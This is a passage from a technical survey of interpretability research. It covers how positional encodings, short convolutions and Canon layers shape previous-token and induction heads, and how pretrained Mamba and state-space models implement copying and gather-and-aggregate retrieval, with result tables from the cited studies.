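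Arora and colleagues' models had at most three layers, and each text contained a single question about artificial symbols. A deep model trained on ordinary language can connect a key with its value in many more places and need not use only one. The flexible two-layer method on Treecall may be a better guide to such models than the convolution on associative recall, and researchers have found two-step retrieval in pretrained Mamba models. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, a study of how a pretrained Mamba completes a sentence with the right name, reports that convolutions also play a part, with those in layer 39 shifting names one position forward.

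## How positional encodings and neighbour mixing change which heads form

An induction circuit needs a component that adds information about "Harry" to the position of "Potter". In many of the small recurrent models that researchers have analysed, a short convolution does this. A standard transformer has no convolution, and its basic attention scores $k_i^\top q_t$ depend only on the vectors at the two positions, so reordering the earlier tokens would not change a first-layer head's output. Transformers therefore use a positional encoding, and the choice of encoding affects how their previous-token heads work, how easily these heads form during training, and how far into a text they keep working.

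### Five ways to score a pair of positions

*Deconstructing Positional Information* (Zihan Gu et al., 2025) divides positional encodings into two groups. Additive encodings add a positional term to the token vectors or to the attention scores. Multiplicative encodings, of which RoPE is the main example, change how queries and keys match. The table shows the score of position $i$ for a query at position $t$, before the softmax.

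| Scheme | Score |
|---|---|
| Absolute positions | $(W_K(e_i+p_i))^\top W_Q(e_t+p_t)$ |
| Relative bias | $k_i^\top q_t + b_{t-i}$ |
| ALiBi | $k_i^\top q_t - m_h\,(t-i)$ |
| RoPE | $k_i^\top R_{t-i}\, q_t$ |
| NoPE | $k_i^\top q_t$ |

In the first row, which describes the first layer, $e_i$ is the vector for the token at position $i$ and $p_i$ is the vector for the position itself. GPT-2 learns a separate $p_i$ for each position. To build a previous-token head, training has to find matrices that match $p_t$ with $p_{t-1}$ for every $t$.

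A relative bias makes it much easier for a head to attend to the previous token. The model learns one number $b_k$ for each distance $k$, and a head with a large $b_1$ attends to the previous token at any position in the text.

ALiBi fixes its position biases in advance, and they fall linearly with distance. Head $h$ out of $H$ has the slope $m_h = 2^{-8h/H}$, so with eight heads the slopes run from 1/2 to 1/256. The current token always gets the highest bias. If every token matched the query equally well, the steepest head would put 39% of its weight on the current token and 24% on the previous one. To attend mostly to the previous token, a head must also use the content match, for example by giving each token a low score with itself.

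RoPE splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly from one token to the next and others slowly. In the dot product of a query and a key, their rotations combine into a single rotation $R_{t-i}$ that depends only on the distance between the two tokens.

NoPE adds nothing to the attention score, but the causal mask, which prevents attention to later tokens, still provides some information about position. If the text begins with a special marker, a head that attends equally to all available tokens gives the marker a weight of $1/t$ at position $t$, and later layers can estimate the position from this weight. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) states that a three-layer transformer without any positional encoding can implement an induction head.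 This is one layer more than the usual circuit, perhaps because one layer must first compute the positions.

### Why absolute positions fail late in a sequence

Wang and Sato's main results concern two-layer transformers trained on random sequences. In these sequences, a particular output token always follows each "trigger" token, so the model can predict the output when a trigger reappears.

For absolute positions, they use a theorem by Bietti and colleagues about the start of training. The theorem assumes that three weight matrices start at zero and that training updates them one after another, with a single gradient step each. Apart from constants and a term that shrinks with the size of the vocabulary, the learned match between $p_t$ and $p_{t-1}$ then has the strength

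$$\frac{1}{t}\left(1-\frac{1}{t}\right) P(\text{first trigger at position } t-1).$$

If the first trigger is equally likely to appear anywhere, the match at position 200 is only about a tenth as strong as the one at position 20. The factor $1/t$ arises because an untrained first layer spreads its attention evenly over all $t$ tokens. The previous token makes up only $1/t$ of what the head passes on, so the training signal about it is weak. The last factor is a second problem because each pair of neighboring positions needs its own match, and a sequence helps train that match only if its first trigger is in the right place.

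With the relative encoding that Wang and Sato analyze, the previous token's key always contains the same vector $r_{-1}$, which means "one back". Examples from every position strengthen the same match, so its strength doesn't depend on $t$.

Their experiments agree with the theory. After training on sequences of 256 tokens, the relative model had learned over 90% of the matches it needed. The absolute model failed to attend to the previous token at most positions after 128, even though its training sequences were twice that long. In a second experiment, they trained on 128 tokens and tested on up to 256:

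| Encoding | Accuracy, first 128 tokens | Accuracy, all 256 | Attention score, first 128 | Attention score, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The absolute model lost almost two thirds of its attention score but only 3.5 points of accuracy, probably because most triggers appear early as well as late, and the induction head needs only one early occurrence to find the answer. The worst case is a trigger that first appears after position 128.

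Absolute positions do better in one situation, when tokens come from outside the training distribution. Wang and Sato point out that only the absolute model can then still attend to the previous token. In their relative encoding, the query contains only the current token, so the model has to learn a match between $r_{-1}$ and each token in the vocabulary, and it has not learned one for a new token. The absolute model can match $p_t$ with $p_{t-1}$, which works for any token. The relative model's weakness comes from their choice of encoding. A relative bias $b_1$ should not have it, because the bias is the same for all tokens.

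The theorem covers only the first steps of training, and real models with absolute positions get past this stage. GPT-2, for example, has strong previous-token and induction heads.

### How RoPE produces a previous-token head

A RoPE head that always attends one token back has to ignore what the tokens are. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated how heads in Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B do this. They studied heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back, which produces a diagonal line in the attention map. These include previous-token heads, which attend one token back, and heads in Qwen2.5-7B that attend more than 500 tokens back.

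In these heads, the queries before rotation point in almost the same direction for every token, and so do the keys. Cheng and colleagues trace this to the token vectors, which lie roughly on a cone. The head's matrices project them onto the cone's axis, which removes most of the differences between tokens. With nearly constant queries and keys, the score depends almost entirely on distance:

$$\text{score}(t,i) \approx \sum_{\ell} A_\ell \cos\big(\theta_\ell\,(t-i)+\varphi_\ell\big).$$

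Each term comes from one pair of coordinates. RoPE fixes its rotation speed $\theta_\ell$, and the learned queries and keys determine its size $A_\ell$ and its shift $\varphi_\ell$.

Setting $\varphi_\ell = -\theta_\ell$ makes every cosine in a head's score peak at a distance of one. Suppose the head uses a single pair that rotates by 1 radian per token. The score is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for the tokens on either side of it. Because the cosine repeats, the token seven positions back scores 0.96. Adding a second pair that rotates by 0.56 radians per token raises the previous token's score to 2 and lowers the score of the token seven back to about zero. A weaker false peak remains 13 tokens back, and further pairs can reduce it.

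Slow rotations do little to distinguish neighbouring tokens, because a pair of dimensions that rotates by 0.001 radians per token gives them almost identical scores. Cheng and colleagues found that fast and medium rotations produce the diagonal patterns in the real models and that slow ones contribute little.

The patterns also appeared on randomly generated prompts, as expected if the heads respond only to distance. Cheng and colleagues prove that gradient descent produces such heads in a small attention-only transformer if the token vectors lie on a cone and the rotation speeds meet a certain condition.

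RoPE may also concentrate positional processing in fewer heads. Gu and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to estimate the distance between two trigger words, then switched off one head at a time. In the RoPE model, switching off one first-layer head reduced accuracy by about 60%, while switching off any other head had almost no effect. They attribute this to RoPE's multiplicative form.

This result is hard to compare with other encodings because most of them did badly on the task. Absolute positions came second, ALiBi struggled, and the relative bias and NoPE failed completely. A model that hasn't learned to measure distance has no distance computation to concentrate in one head or spread over several. The task also isn't induction, so the critical head isn't necessarily a previous-token head.

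### The same circuit in seven pretrained models

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) examined heads in seven models that people use. Three have learned absolute positions (GPT-2 small, OPT-1.3B and GPT-Neo-1.3B), one has ALiBi (BLOOM-1b1), and three have RoPE (Pythia-410m, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B).

Li analyzed the matrix $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, which a head uses to score how well two token vectors match. If $M$ is symmetric, swapping the two vectors doesn't change the score. If it acts partly like a rotation, the order matters, and some of its eigenvalues are complex. Li ranked all the heads in each model by the size of the eigenvalues' imaginary parts. The table shows the median rank of the five strongest previous-token heads, where 0 is the least rotational head in the model and 1 the most.

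| Model | Encoding | Median rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned absolute | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned absolute | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410m | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | RoPE on a quarter of dimensions | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | RoPE on all dimensions | 0.79 |

With absolute positions, a head can find the previous token by looking for a similar position vector. The next token would match just as well, but the causal mask excludes it, so $M$ needs no rotation. ALiBi needs none either, because it supplies position outside $M$. Under RoPE, the head uses rotations to get the direction right. The RoPE models do not overlap with the others, but seven models are a small sample, and only one of them uses ALiBi.

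The positional encoding changes how previous-token heads work, but induction heads seem to use them in the same way, which leaves the two-step circuit in place. Li took three induction heads from each of GPT-2 and Pythia-410m and compared their query-key matrices with the output of every head in earlier layers. For all six induction heads, the best fit among 60 to 176 candidates was the model's main previous-token head.

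Li then tested the first step directly by removing the directional part of RoPE from one head at a time, which makes that head's positional score the same for one token back as for one token ahead. The head with the largest effect on induction was the strongest previous-token head in both Pythia models and the second strongest in Llama-3-8B.

| Model | Induction loss before | After |
|---|---|---|
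| Pythia-410m | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In Pythia-410m, the intervention lowered the typical probability of the correct token from about 59% to 11%. That is still far above chance, so some copying survives, although Li writes that the intervention eliminates induction. In each model, at least 92% of heads changed the loss by less than 0.01. Several other strong previous-token heads also had almost no effect, perhaps because they can stand in for one another.

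Intervening on a trained model shows what that model relies on, but another model might not need it. To test this, Li trained two-layer transformers on sequences that each follow their own random rule for which token comes next, and penalized particular kinds of matching during training. Every model still learned induction, but more slowly.

| Encoding | Restriction | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Symmetric $M$ | 2.9 times |
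| RoPE | Symmetric $M$ | 1.7 times |
| RoPE | No directional part | 1.4 times |

Without a restriction, the absolute models learned induction in 600 steps and the RoPE models in about 940. This doesn't contradict Wang and Sato, whose result concerns weak matches at late positions rather than how soon the circuit appears. The slowdown for absolute models is more surprising, because the large models with absolute positions have roughly symmetric previous-token heads. Li suggests that symmetric solutions exist but take longer to find, and that large models train long enough to find them.

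In saved checkpoints of Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, the attention to the previous token in the head that became the previous-token head rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction and the rotational pattern in the weights appeared in the same period. Before then, Li could not reliably tell from the weights which head would become the previous-token head.

### Position in recurrent layers

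Recurrent layers process tokens in order and usually have no explicit positional encoding, but their decay encodes distance much as ALiBi does. If a Mamba-2 head keeps 90% of its state at each step, it multiplies the weight of a token $n$ positions back by $0.9^n$, or $e^{-0.105n}$. An ALiBi head with a slope of 0.105 applies the same factor before the softmax normalizes its weights. However, Mamba-2 computes its decay from the input, so the slope changes from token to token.

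Decay shares ALiBi's drawback of always favoring the current token over the previous one. A short convolution can pick out the previous token exactly because it has a separate weight for each distance.

The mimetic initialization that helped Trockman and colleagues' Mamba models learn to copy weakens both sources of positional information at the start of training. Allen-Zhu (2025) tested it on a broader set of tasks in *Physics of Language Models* and found that it did not help Mamba-2 and often hurt its performance. The weaker positional information may be one reason, though Allen-Zhu did not test this.

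### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu's main proposal, in Part 4.1 of the series, is to give every architecture a short convolution. A Canon layer adds a mixture of the last four vectors to the current one:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \sum_{j=0}^{3} w_j \odot h_{t-j}.$$

Canon layers are named after the musical canon, in which voices repeat a melody with a delay. The convolution works like the one in Mamba, but Allen-Zhu keeps the original vector $h_t$ alongside the mixture and uses the layer in up to four places per block: before attention, on the queries, keys and values, before the MLP, and within the MLP. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, this adds less than 0.5% to the parameter count.

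A copying test with 500 tokens shows how neighbour mixing affects the first step of induction. A one-layer transformer with RoPE needed a width of at least 128, but a width of 16 was enough after adding either a second attention layer or a Canon layer. This agrees with the lower bound for one-layer transformers.

On harder tasks, Canon layers helped more than saving one attention layer can explain. In one task, the model reads a list of links such as A→C and C→F in random order and has to say where a chain of several links leads. A 12-layer transformer with RoPE scored near zero on chains of four links, but adding Canon layers raised its score above 50% even on chains of eight. In a version where each name took five to seven tokens, more than a Canon layer can cover, the transformer failed without Canon layers and followed chains of 16 links with them.

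Canon layers that joined neighboring tokens only in the first block produced a small part of this gain. In some runs, models learned single lookups equally fast with and without Canon layers. Allen-Zhu argues that models learn long chains by building on shorter ones, and that direct connections between neighbors in every layer help training adjust the earlier steps. If so, a standard transformer could eventually learn the same tasks, but it would take much longer.

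### NoPE transformers and linear models with Canon layers

Canon layers helped NoPE transformers the most. Without Canon layers, these models scored close to zero on nearly all of Allen-Zhu's tasks. Adding the layers brought them roughly level with RoPE models that also had Canon layers, and slightly ahead on long chains. They fell behind on generating text from a complex grammar, where distances between far-apart tokens matter more.

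NoPE with Canon layers also clearly beat ALiBi and Hard-ALiBi. Hard-ALiBi, which Jelassi and colleagues used in their best copying transformer, gives some heads a hard limit on how far back they can attend. This limit indicates only that a token is nearby, whereas a Canon layer can identify the token exactly one position back.

The best combination used Canon layers and applied RoPE to only a quarter of the dimensions. A little RoPE still helps with longer distances, while the Canon layers handle the nearest tokens. Putting Canon layers in only the first block was especially inadequate for NoPE models, which suggests that models need to find neighbouring tokens at every depth.

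These results make it likely that a transformer with Canon layers needs fewer previous-token heads. Allen-Zhu compared scores but did not examine heads, so a transformer with both Canon layers and RoPE may still form previous-token heads.

Canon layers helped gated linear attention (GLA), which has a separate decay for each key dimension, more than any other linear model. With them, GLA could follow chains of four links instead of one, and its results matched or exceeded Mamba-2's. When Allen-Zhu removed Mamba-2's own convolution, its performance fell to that of plain GLA. Gated DeltaNet without its convolution did about as well as before on lookups in the text, but lost its ability to do arithmetic and follow the grammar. This fits Boesch and Wee's finding that Gated DeltaNet depends less on a convolution than Mamba-2 does.

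Even with Canon layers, the linear models followed chains only a quarter to half as long as the transformers did, and they struggled to reach 99% accuracy on one or two links. Memory size was not the cause, since one version of the task requires less than 1,700 bits and each Mamba-2 layer stores about 1.2 million numbers.

### The retrieval gap at 8 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether these results hold for ordinary text. The 64 training runs used models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and one or two trillion tokens each. In the transformers, adding Canon layers and applying RoPE to only a quarter of the dimensions raised the average score on 13 standard benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. These runs do not separate the effect of the Canon layers from that of the reduced RoPE.

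The linear models already had a convolution inside each recurrent layer, and Allen-Zhu added Canon layers around it. An improved Gated DeltaNet led an improved GLA by up to 1.1 points without the Canon layers, but the two models were within 0.3 points of each other at every size with them, and their training losses were nearly identical.

Allen-Zhu concludes that the delta rule may contribute little beyond mixing nearby tokens. The evidence for this is good on standard benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge stored in the weights. It is weaker for texts that pair an old key with a new value, where the delta rule has a clear theoretical advantage.

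A simple retrieval test reveals a difference that the benchmarks miss. The prompt gives the birth years of five people, with unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements, and asks for the first person's year. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. Without the extra text, all models scored at least 99%. The 8-billion-parameter models compared as follows:

| Unrelated text | Transformers | Linear models |
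|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 tokens | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.6% with Canon layers | at most 50.2% |

The figures for linear models include models with Canon layers, so mixing neighbours does not close the gap. A linear model still has to keep the five names and years in its state while it processes thousands of other tokens, and then find the right one. Its state has more than enough room for them, but Allen-Zhu's scores do not show whether the model loses the information or keeps it and fails to read it out.

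The delta rule gave no consistent advantage here either. With Canon layers and 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, GLA scored 71.4% and Gated DeltaNet 54.9% at 3 billion parameters. At 8 billion, Gated DeltaNet scored slightly higher, 68.2% to 66.6%.

For the transformers, the changes made the biggest difference near the limit of their training length. At 1.3 billion parameters and with 4,000 tokens of unrelated text, the standard transformer scored 39.8% and the one with Canon layers and less RoPE scored 93.1%. These prompts can slightly exceed the training length of 4,096 tokens. With 5,000 tokens of unrelated text, standard transformers of every size scored below 3%, while the modified ones scored 27% to 70%. Allen-Zhu considers the reduced RoPE a likely cause, because full RoPE often works poorly at distances longer than those in training.

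### Hybrids without positional encoding

A hybrid already has recurrent layers that process tokens in order, so its attention layers may not need RoPE. MambaFormer, a small research model, begins with a Mamba layer instead of a positional encoding. Jamba, a large hybrid from AI21 Labs, combines Mamba layers with attention layers that have no positional encoding (NoPE). Kimi Linear, from Moonshot AI, also uses NoPE in its attention layers, and its recurrent layers use Kimi Delta Attention.

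Jamba reports similar scores for a smaller model trained with and without RoPE, and suggests that the Mamba layers before the attention layers already provide information about position. Kimi Linear also leaves position to the recurrent layers, partly so that the model can be extended to longer texts without readjusting RoPE's rotation speeds. In its comparison, the version without RoPE did better on long texts.

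An induction circuit can work in a hybrid model whose attention has no positional encoding (NoPE). The circuit's first step needs exact information about neighbouring tokens, which a convolution in a recurrent layer can supply. NoPE suits the second step well because the attention score doesn't depend on how far back the match is. Allen-Zhu's NoPE transformers support this explanation, since adding short convolutions was enough to make them competitive.

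The comparisons for Jamba and Kimi Linear measured only task scores, which can't show which heads formed. If the recurrent layers perform the first step, a NoPE hybrid should have few previous-token heads in its attention layers, and its induction heads should stop working when the convolutions are removed from the recurrent layers below them. In a hybrid with RoPE, attention heads could also learn the first step. To test this, researchers would have to train two hybrids that differ only in positional encoding and search both for previous-token heads.

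## Copying circuits in pretrained attention-free models

Researchers have also traced parts of the copying process in several Mamba models with dozens of layers, pretrained on ordinary text. They first used short sentences and repeated pairs of tokens, and later multiple-choice questions.

### Retrieving a name in Mamba-370M

Indirect object identification is the task of completing text such as "Ann, Bob and Cara went to the park. Cara and Ann gave a kite to" with "Bob". A model has to find the name that has appeared only once and copy it. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba*, Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso examined how Mamba-370M, a pretrained model with 48 layers, does this. It answers about 96% of such prompts correctly.

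Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first ran the model on a prompt and replaced one layer's input at one position with the input from a prompt containing a different name. The answer changed most when they did this in layer 0 or layer 39. They then tested which layers have to move information between positions. They gave the convolution in every layer, and therefore the recurrence after it, vectors from the altered prompt. Then they restored one layer at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved accuracy, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first. Layer 15 was also in every final set of restored layers, but layer 0 was in only 18% of them, so it seems mostly to process each token separately.

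In layer 39, the convolution moves each name one position forward. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced the convolution's contribution from one distance at a time and found that only the contribution from one token back mattered, at the position just after a name. The layer therefore writes "Bob" into its state while it processes the following "and".

To check this, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso took the vectors that enter the recurrence just after each name and averaged them over many prompts. When they subtracted one name's average and added another's, the model switched to the new name more than 95% of the time.

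These swaps worked well among the first three names in a prompt but much less well between a first mention and a repeat. The first three names also have different neighboring words, so the neighboring words don't explain this. An earlier layer probably compares the names and marks the repeated ones, which would let layer 39 pick out the unmarked name. Nobody has traced that earlier step. If it exists, Mamba-370M needs at least two layers for this task, but the first marks repeated names instead of attaching a key to a value.

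### A repeated pair in Mamba-130M

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) studied plain induction in Mamba-130M, a smaller model with 24 layers. Their texts were random tokens in which a pair A B occurred once and A appeared again 8 to 128 tokens after its first appearance. They used path patching, a form of transplant in which a replaced activation can affect the output only along chosen routes. They measured the logit of B, its raw score before the softmax. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 9 in B's logit divides the odds of B by about 8,000.

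Replacing the state just before the second A had by far the largest effect in layer 17. The same replacement lowered the logit by 0.7 to 2.0 in layer 20 and had little effect in most other layers. Wang and colleagues then worked backward to find how the pair had entered the state of layer 17. The ranges below cover the different distances between the two As.

| What they replaced in layer 17 | Token that differed in the altered text | Fall in the logit of B |
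|---|---|---|
| State just before the second A | B | 8.1 to 10.2 |
| Input to the recurrence at B | B | at most 0.01 |
| Input to the recurrence one position after B | B | 9.1 to 16.8 |
| Input to the convolution at B | B | 9.1 to 15.2 |
| Input to the convolution at the first A | A | 8.3 to 11.4 |
| Input to the convolution at B | A | at most 1.5 |

At the token after B, the convolution combines B from one position back with A from two positions back, and the recurrence stores the result. When A appears again, the layer reads B from its state.

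The last row shows whether an earlier layer had already performed the first step by copying A to the position of B, as a previous-token head does in a transformer. If one had, replacing the vector at B with one from a text with a different A should have ruined the prediction. The replacement had little effect, and the same replacement one position later had almost none. This is therefore direct retrieval, in which layer 17 joins A and B and retrieves the pair with little help from earlier layers.

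Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. This fairly describes what the circuit computes, but a transformer needs two layers for the computation, while Mamba-130M does nearly all of it in one.

They call the delay of one position the "Off-by-One motif" and also found it when they gave their model the names task. It matches the shift in layer 39 of Mamba-370M and the pattern in the small Mamba models of Arora, Rathi and colleagues, where key and value usually came together at the next key, one position after the value. The delay appears in models of very different sizes, but neither team that studied pretrained models could explain it.

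In principle, Mamba does not need the delay. The layers that Huang and colleagues built by hand store each value at its own position, and so did the simplified Mamba that Koren and colleagues trained. One possible reason for the delay, which no experiment has tested, is that Mamba's keys, values and queries all come from the same convolution. If the layer stores a pair only after both tokens have moved back one position, it can use the weights for the current token for queries, which may make stored tokens and queried tokens easier to tell apart.

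### Gathering a line and picking the right one

A convolution can join two neighboring tokens, but the useful unit in a text is often longer, such as a line in a list. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, describe a two-step mechanism for such cases, which they call gather-and-aggregate. Suppose a prompt contains the question "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", lists "A. Venus", "B. Mercury", "C. Mars" and "D. Earth" on separate lines, and ends with "Answer:". The model has to reply with a letter. In Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer from Meta with 32 layers, two heads do much of the computation that selects this letter.

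1. A gather head in layer 16 moves information from each answer line to the line's last token, the line break. The vector at the second line break then contains both "B" and "Mercury".
2. An aggregate head in layer 17 acts at the end of the prompt. It compares its query with the summaries at the line breaks, gives most of its weight to the one that fits the question, and copies the letter from it.

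The knowledge that Mercury is closest to the Sun comes from elsewhere in the model. The two heads connect that knowledge with a letter in the prompt. Earlier research found similar heads in Chinchilla, a transformer with 70 billion parameters, and described them as specialized for multiple-choice questions. Bick and colleagues argue that such heads do retrieval more generally.

The second example is a dictionary with one entry per line, such as "candle:84", followed by a question about one key. A gather head can combine "candle" and "84" at the end of the line, and an aggregate head can then find the summary that contains "candle" and return 84. An induction circuit works similarly on a segment of only two tokens, with the previous-token head doing the gathering. However, an induction head copies the token at the position it attends to, while an aggregate head copies information that the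 gather head moved there.

With 20 entries in the dictionary, Llama answered 85.6% of the questions correctly. Removing the gather head in layer 16 lowered this to 76%, and removing the aggregate head in layer 17 instead lowered it to 62%. The aggregate head mattered more as the dictionary grew. Both heads contribute, but the model kept most of its accuracy when either one was removed, so other heads must be able to do the same job.

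### Finding the heads by pruning

Bick and colleagues used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, to find these heads in models without attention. They compared Llama with two pure state-space models, Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses the original Mamba layer, and Llamba-8B, which uses Mamba-2.

Bick and colleagues removed layers one after another, starting from the end of each model. Scores declined steadily on general knowledge tests that do not require answering with a letter. MMLU scores held up until they removed one particular layer, then dropped sharply. The smallest version of each model that still did well on MMLU therefore ended at that layer. They then removed individual layers from this version and found that its last two were critical. Within those two layers, they switched off individual heads, then kept only the ones whose loss had hurt the score.

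| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llamba-8B | Falcon-Mamba-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather heads kept | 1 | 1 | 4 channels |
| Aggregate heads kept | 1 | 2 | 4 channels |
| MMLU score with both kinds | 66.3% | 58.9% | 52.3% |
| Share of the full model's score | 98% | 95% | 86% |
| MMLU score without gather heads | 24.4% | 42.2% | 35.9% |
| MMLU score without aggregate heads | 25.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% |
| MMLU score with neither | 25.6% | 29.8% | 25.0% |

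Random guessing among the four answer letters would score 25%. The pruned Llama kept nearly all of its MMLU score despite losing much of its general knowledge, so for these models the benchmark depends heavily on finding the right letter.

In Llama, neither head is useful without the other, but the state-space models still scored between 36% and 42% with only half of the mechanism. These scores are well above chance, although Bick and colleagues describe the loss as a collapse to nearly random levels. Some information about the right letter must therefore reach the end of the prompt by another route. Earlier layers were all still running and might already have gathered part of each line.

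Bick and colleagues take the larger number of aggregate heads in the state-space models as a sign that each head is weaker. The comparison between Llama and Llamba somewhat supports this. Falcon-Mamba fits less well, because each of its heads is a single channel carrying one number per position, while a Llama head carries 128. Falcon-Mamba keeps most of its score with four aggregate channels, which together carry only four numbers per position.

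### Testing the heads by masking

Pruning shows which heads matter but not what they do, so Bick and colleagues next set to zero every weight that gather-and-aggregate does not need in each remaining head's matrix of weights between positions. Gather heads could then move information only within an answer line and to its last token, and aggregate heads could read only those last tokens. All three models kept their MMLU accuracy under these restrictions.

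This is the best evidence that heads in pure state-space models perform the two roles. The task did not require anything else the heads normally do. However, the masks covered only the last two layers, and masking the recurrence does not stop the short convolution before it from mixing neighboring tokens. The test shows that the two steps are sufficient in those last layers, but some of the gathering could have happened in earlier layers or inside a convolution.

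The unmasked weights of Llama's gather and aggregate heads form sharp patterns, while those in Llamba and Falcon-Mamba are blurrier. In the latter two models, gather heads also draw on tokens outside the line, and aggregate heads put weight on the tokens next to the line break. Bick and colleagues attribute the blur to the recurrent state, which changes gradually from one token to the next. The lack of a softmax may also contribute.

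### Why losing 30 heads hurts Llama more

Pruning can make a few heads seem more important than they are, because no other heads remain to take over their role. Bick and colleagues therefore also tested full models. They switched off each head individually, ranked the heads by the effect on a dictionary task with 20 entries, and then switched off the top 10, 20 or 30 together. The table shows the scores before and after switching off the top 30.

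| Test | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Llamba-8B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.1% | 38.7% | 60.7% | 58.1% |
| Multi-step reasoning (BBH) | 45.1% | 29.0% | 11.0% | 11.4% |
| Finding facts in web pages (SWDE) | 90.8% | 74.0% | 20.0% | 18.1% |
| General knowledge | 68.5% | 64.4% | 69.1% | 68.2% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA), perplexity | 3.4 | 7.3 | 4.1 | 7.4 |

Bick and colleagues attribute the contrast to redundancy, arguing that Llama concentrates retrieval in a few strong heads while Llamba spreads it over many weak ones that can compensate for each other. This may be right, but the results do not establish it. Llamba's scores on the reasoning and web-page tests were so low to begin with that they had little room to fall. On LAMBADA, where the last word usually depends on the passage before it, Llamba's perplexity rose by 82%, not far from Llama's 115%. The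 smaller Llamba-3B lost almost a fifth of its MMLU score after only ten heads were removed.

The choice of heads to ablate may explain much of the MMLU result. Pruning had identified three Llamba heads as critical for MMLU, but none of them is among the 50 that ranked highest on the dictionary task. If the ablation followed that ranking, it did not remove those three heads. Llamba also seems to have answered only about half of the dictionary questions correctly before any ablation, so the task may not be a good way to find the heads it uses for retrieval.

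Llama's ranking is also puzzling because it omits both the gather head and the aggregate head from the pruning experiment, although removing either one lowered dictionary accuracy in the earlier test. Each layer has 32 heads, numbered from 0, but the list contains none above 23, so the search may have skipped the aggregate head, which is number 24. That cannot explain why the gather head, number 22, is missing. The top-ranked head is in layer 12, and removing it alone cut accuracy to 42%. Since removing the listed heads was enough to ruin Llama's MMLU score, retrieval in the full model must involve many more heads than the pair in layers 16 and 17.

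A trailing space in the prompt affects how concentrated retrieval appears. In the ranking experiment, the prompt ended without a space, so the model had to score answers such as "is84". When Bick and colleagues added the space, single heads made a visible difference only with much longer dictionaries. They suggest that the model spreads retrieval over more heads when the space is present.

### Inheritance and independent learning

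If gather-and-aggregate developed independently in models with and without attention, that would suggest the task itself favors this solution. Llamba is weak evidence for this because its developers distilled it from Llama-3.1-8B, training it to reproduce the transformer's behavior. Its gather and aggregate heads are in layers 16 and 17, the same layers as Llama's. Llamba could have inherited this arrangement even if training from scratch would not have produced it.

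Falcon-Mamba did not learn from Llama in this way, yet its critical channels are also slightly past the middle, as in Llama, in layers 35 and 36 of 64. The evidence for independent convergence in pure state-space models therefore comes only from pruning and masking this one model on a single benchmark. Bick and colleagues did not include Falcon-Mamba in the dictionary experiments or in the ablation of 30 heads.

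### Channels that carry repeated sequences

*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) looks for copying in pretrained recurrent models without tracing a whole circuit. Its prompts are random text in which one token appears at several points, each time followed by different tokens, and then once more at the end. Every model tested gave raised probabilities to the tokens that had followed the repeated token earlier, which the paper calls serial recall. The models without standard transformer layers were Mamba-130M, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma-9B, but RecurrentGemma is a hybrid that also contains local attention.

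To find the channels responsible, they gave each channel $c$ in the recurrent blocks a score,

$$s_c = \mathbb{E}\left|\,u_c \,\frac{\partial \log p(y)}{\partial u_c}\right| ,$$

where $u_c$ is what the channel adds to the model's internal vector and $y$ is the token that followed earlier. The score estimates how much the log-probability of $y$ would change without the channel. They then switched off the channels with the highest scores and, for comparison, the same number of random ones. The table shows by how much serial recall fell, with a minus sign where it rose.

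| Share of channels removed | Mamba-130M, high-scoring | Random | Falcon3-Mamba-7B, high-scoring | Random | RecurrentGemma-9B, high-scoring | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68% | −92% | 11% | 36% | −17% | 10% |
| 5% | 98% | 6% | 93% | 11% | 68% | 43% |
| 10% | 94% | 58% | 90% | 39% | 97% | 59% |

At 5%, the difference is large in both pure state-space models. At 1%, the results are erratic. Random removal hurt Falcon3-Mamba more than targeted removal did, and it nearly doubled serial recall in Mamba-130M. Bajaj and colleagues rightly do not equate these channels with induction heads. The score picks out any channel that affects the correct answer, including channels the model needs for prediction in general. The experiment also does not separate channels that join a token with its successor from those that retrieve the successor later.

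Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, compared Mamba's recurrent states at matching positions in a repeated sequence. The states were very similar, which they interpret as recognition of the repeated pattern. This is much weaker evidence than an ablation, because the model has just processed the same tokens at matching positions. Its states would be similar even if they held only the last few tokens and the model could not copy.

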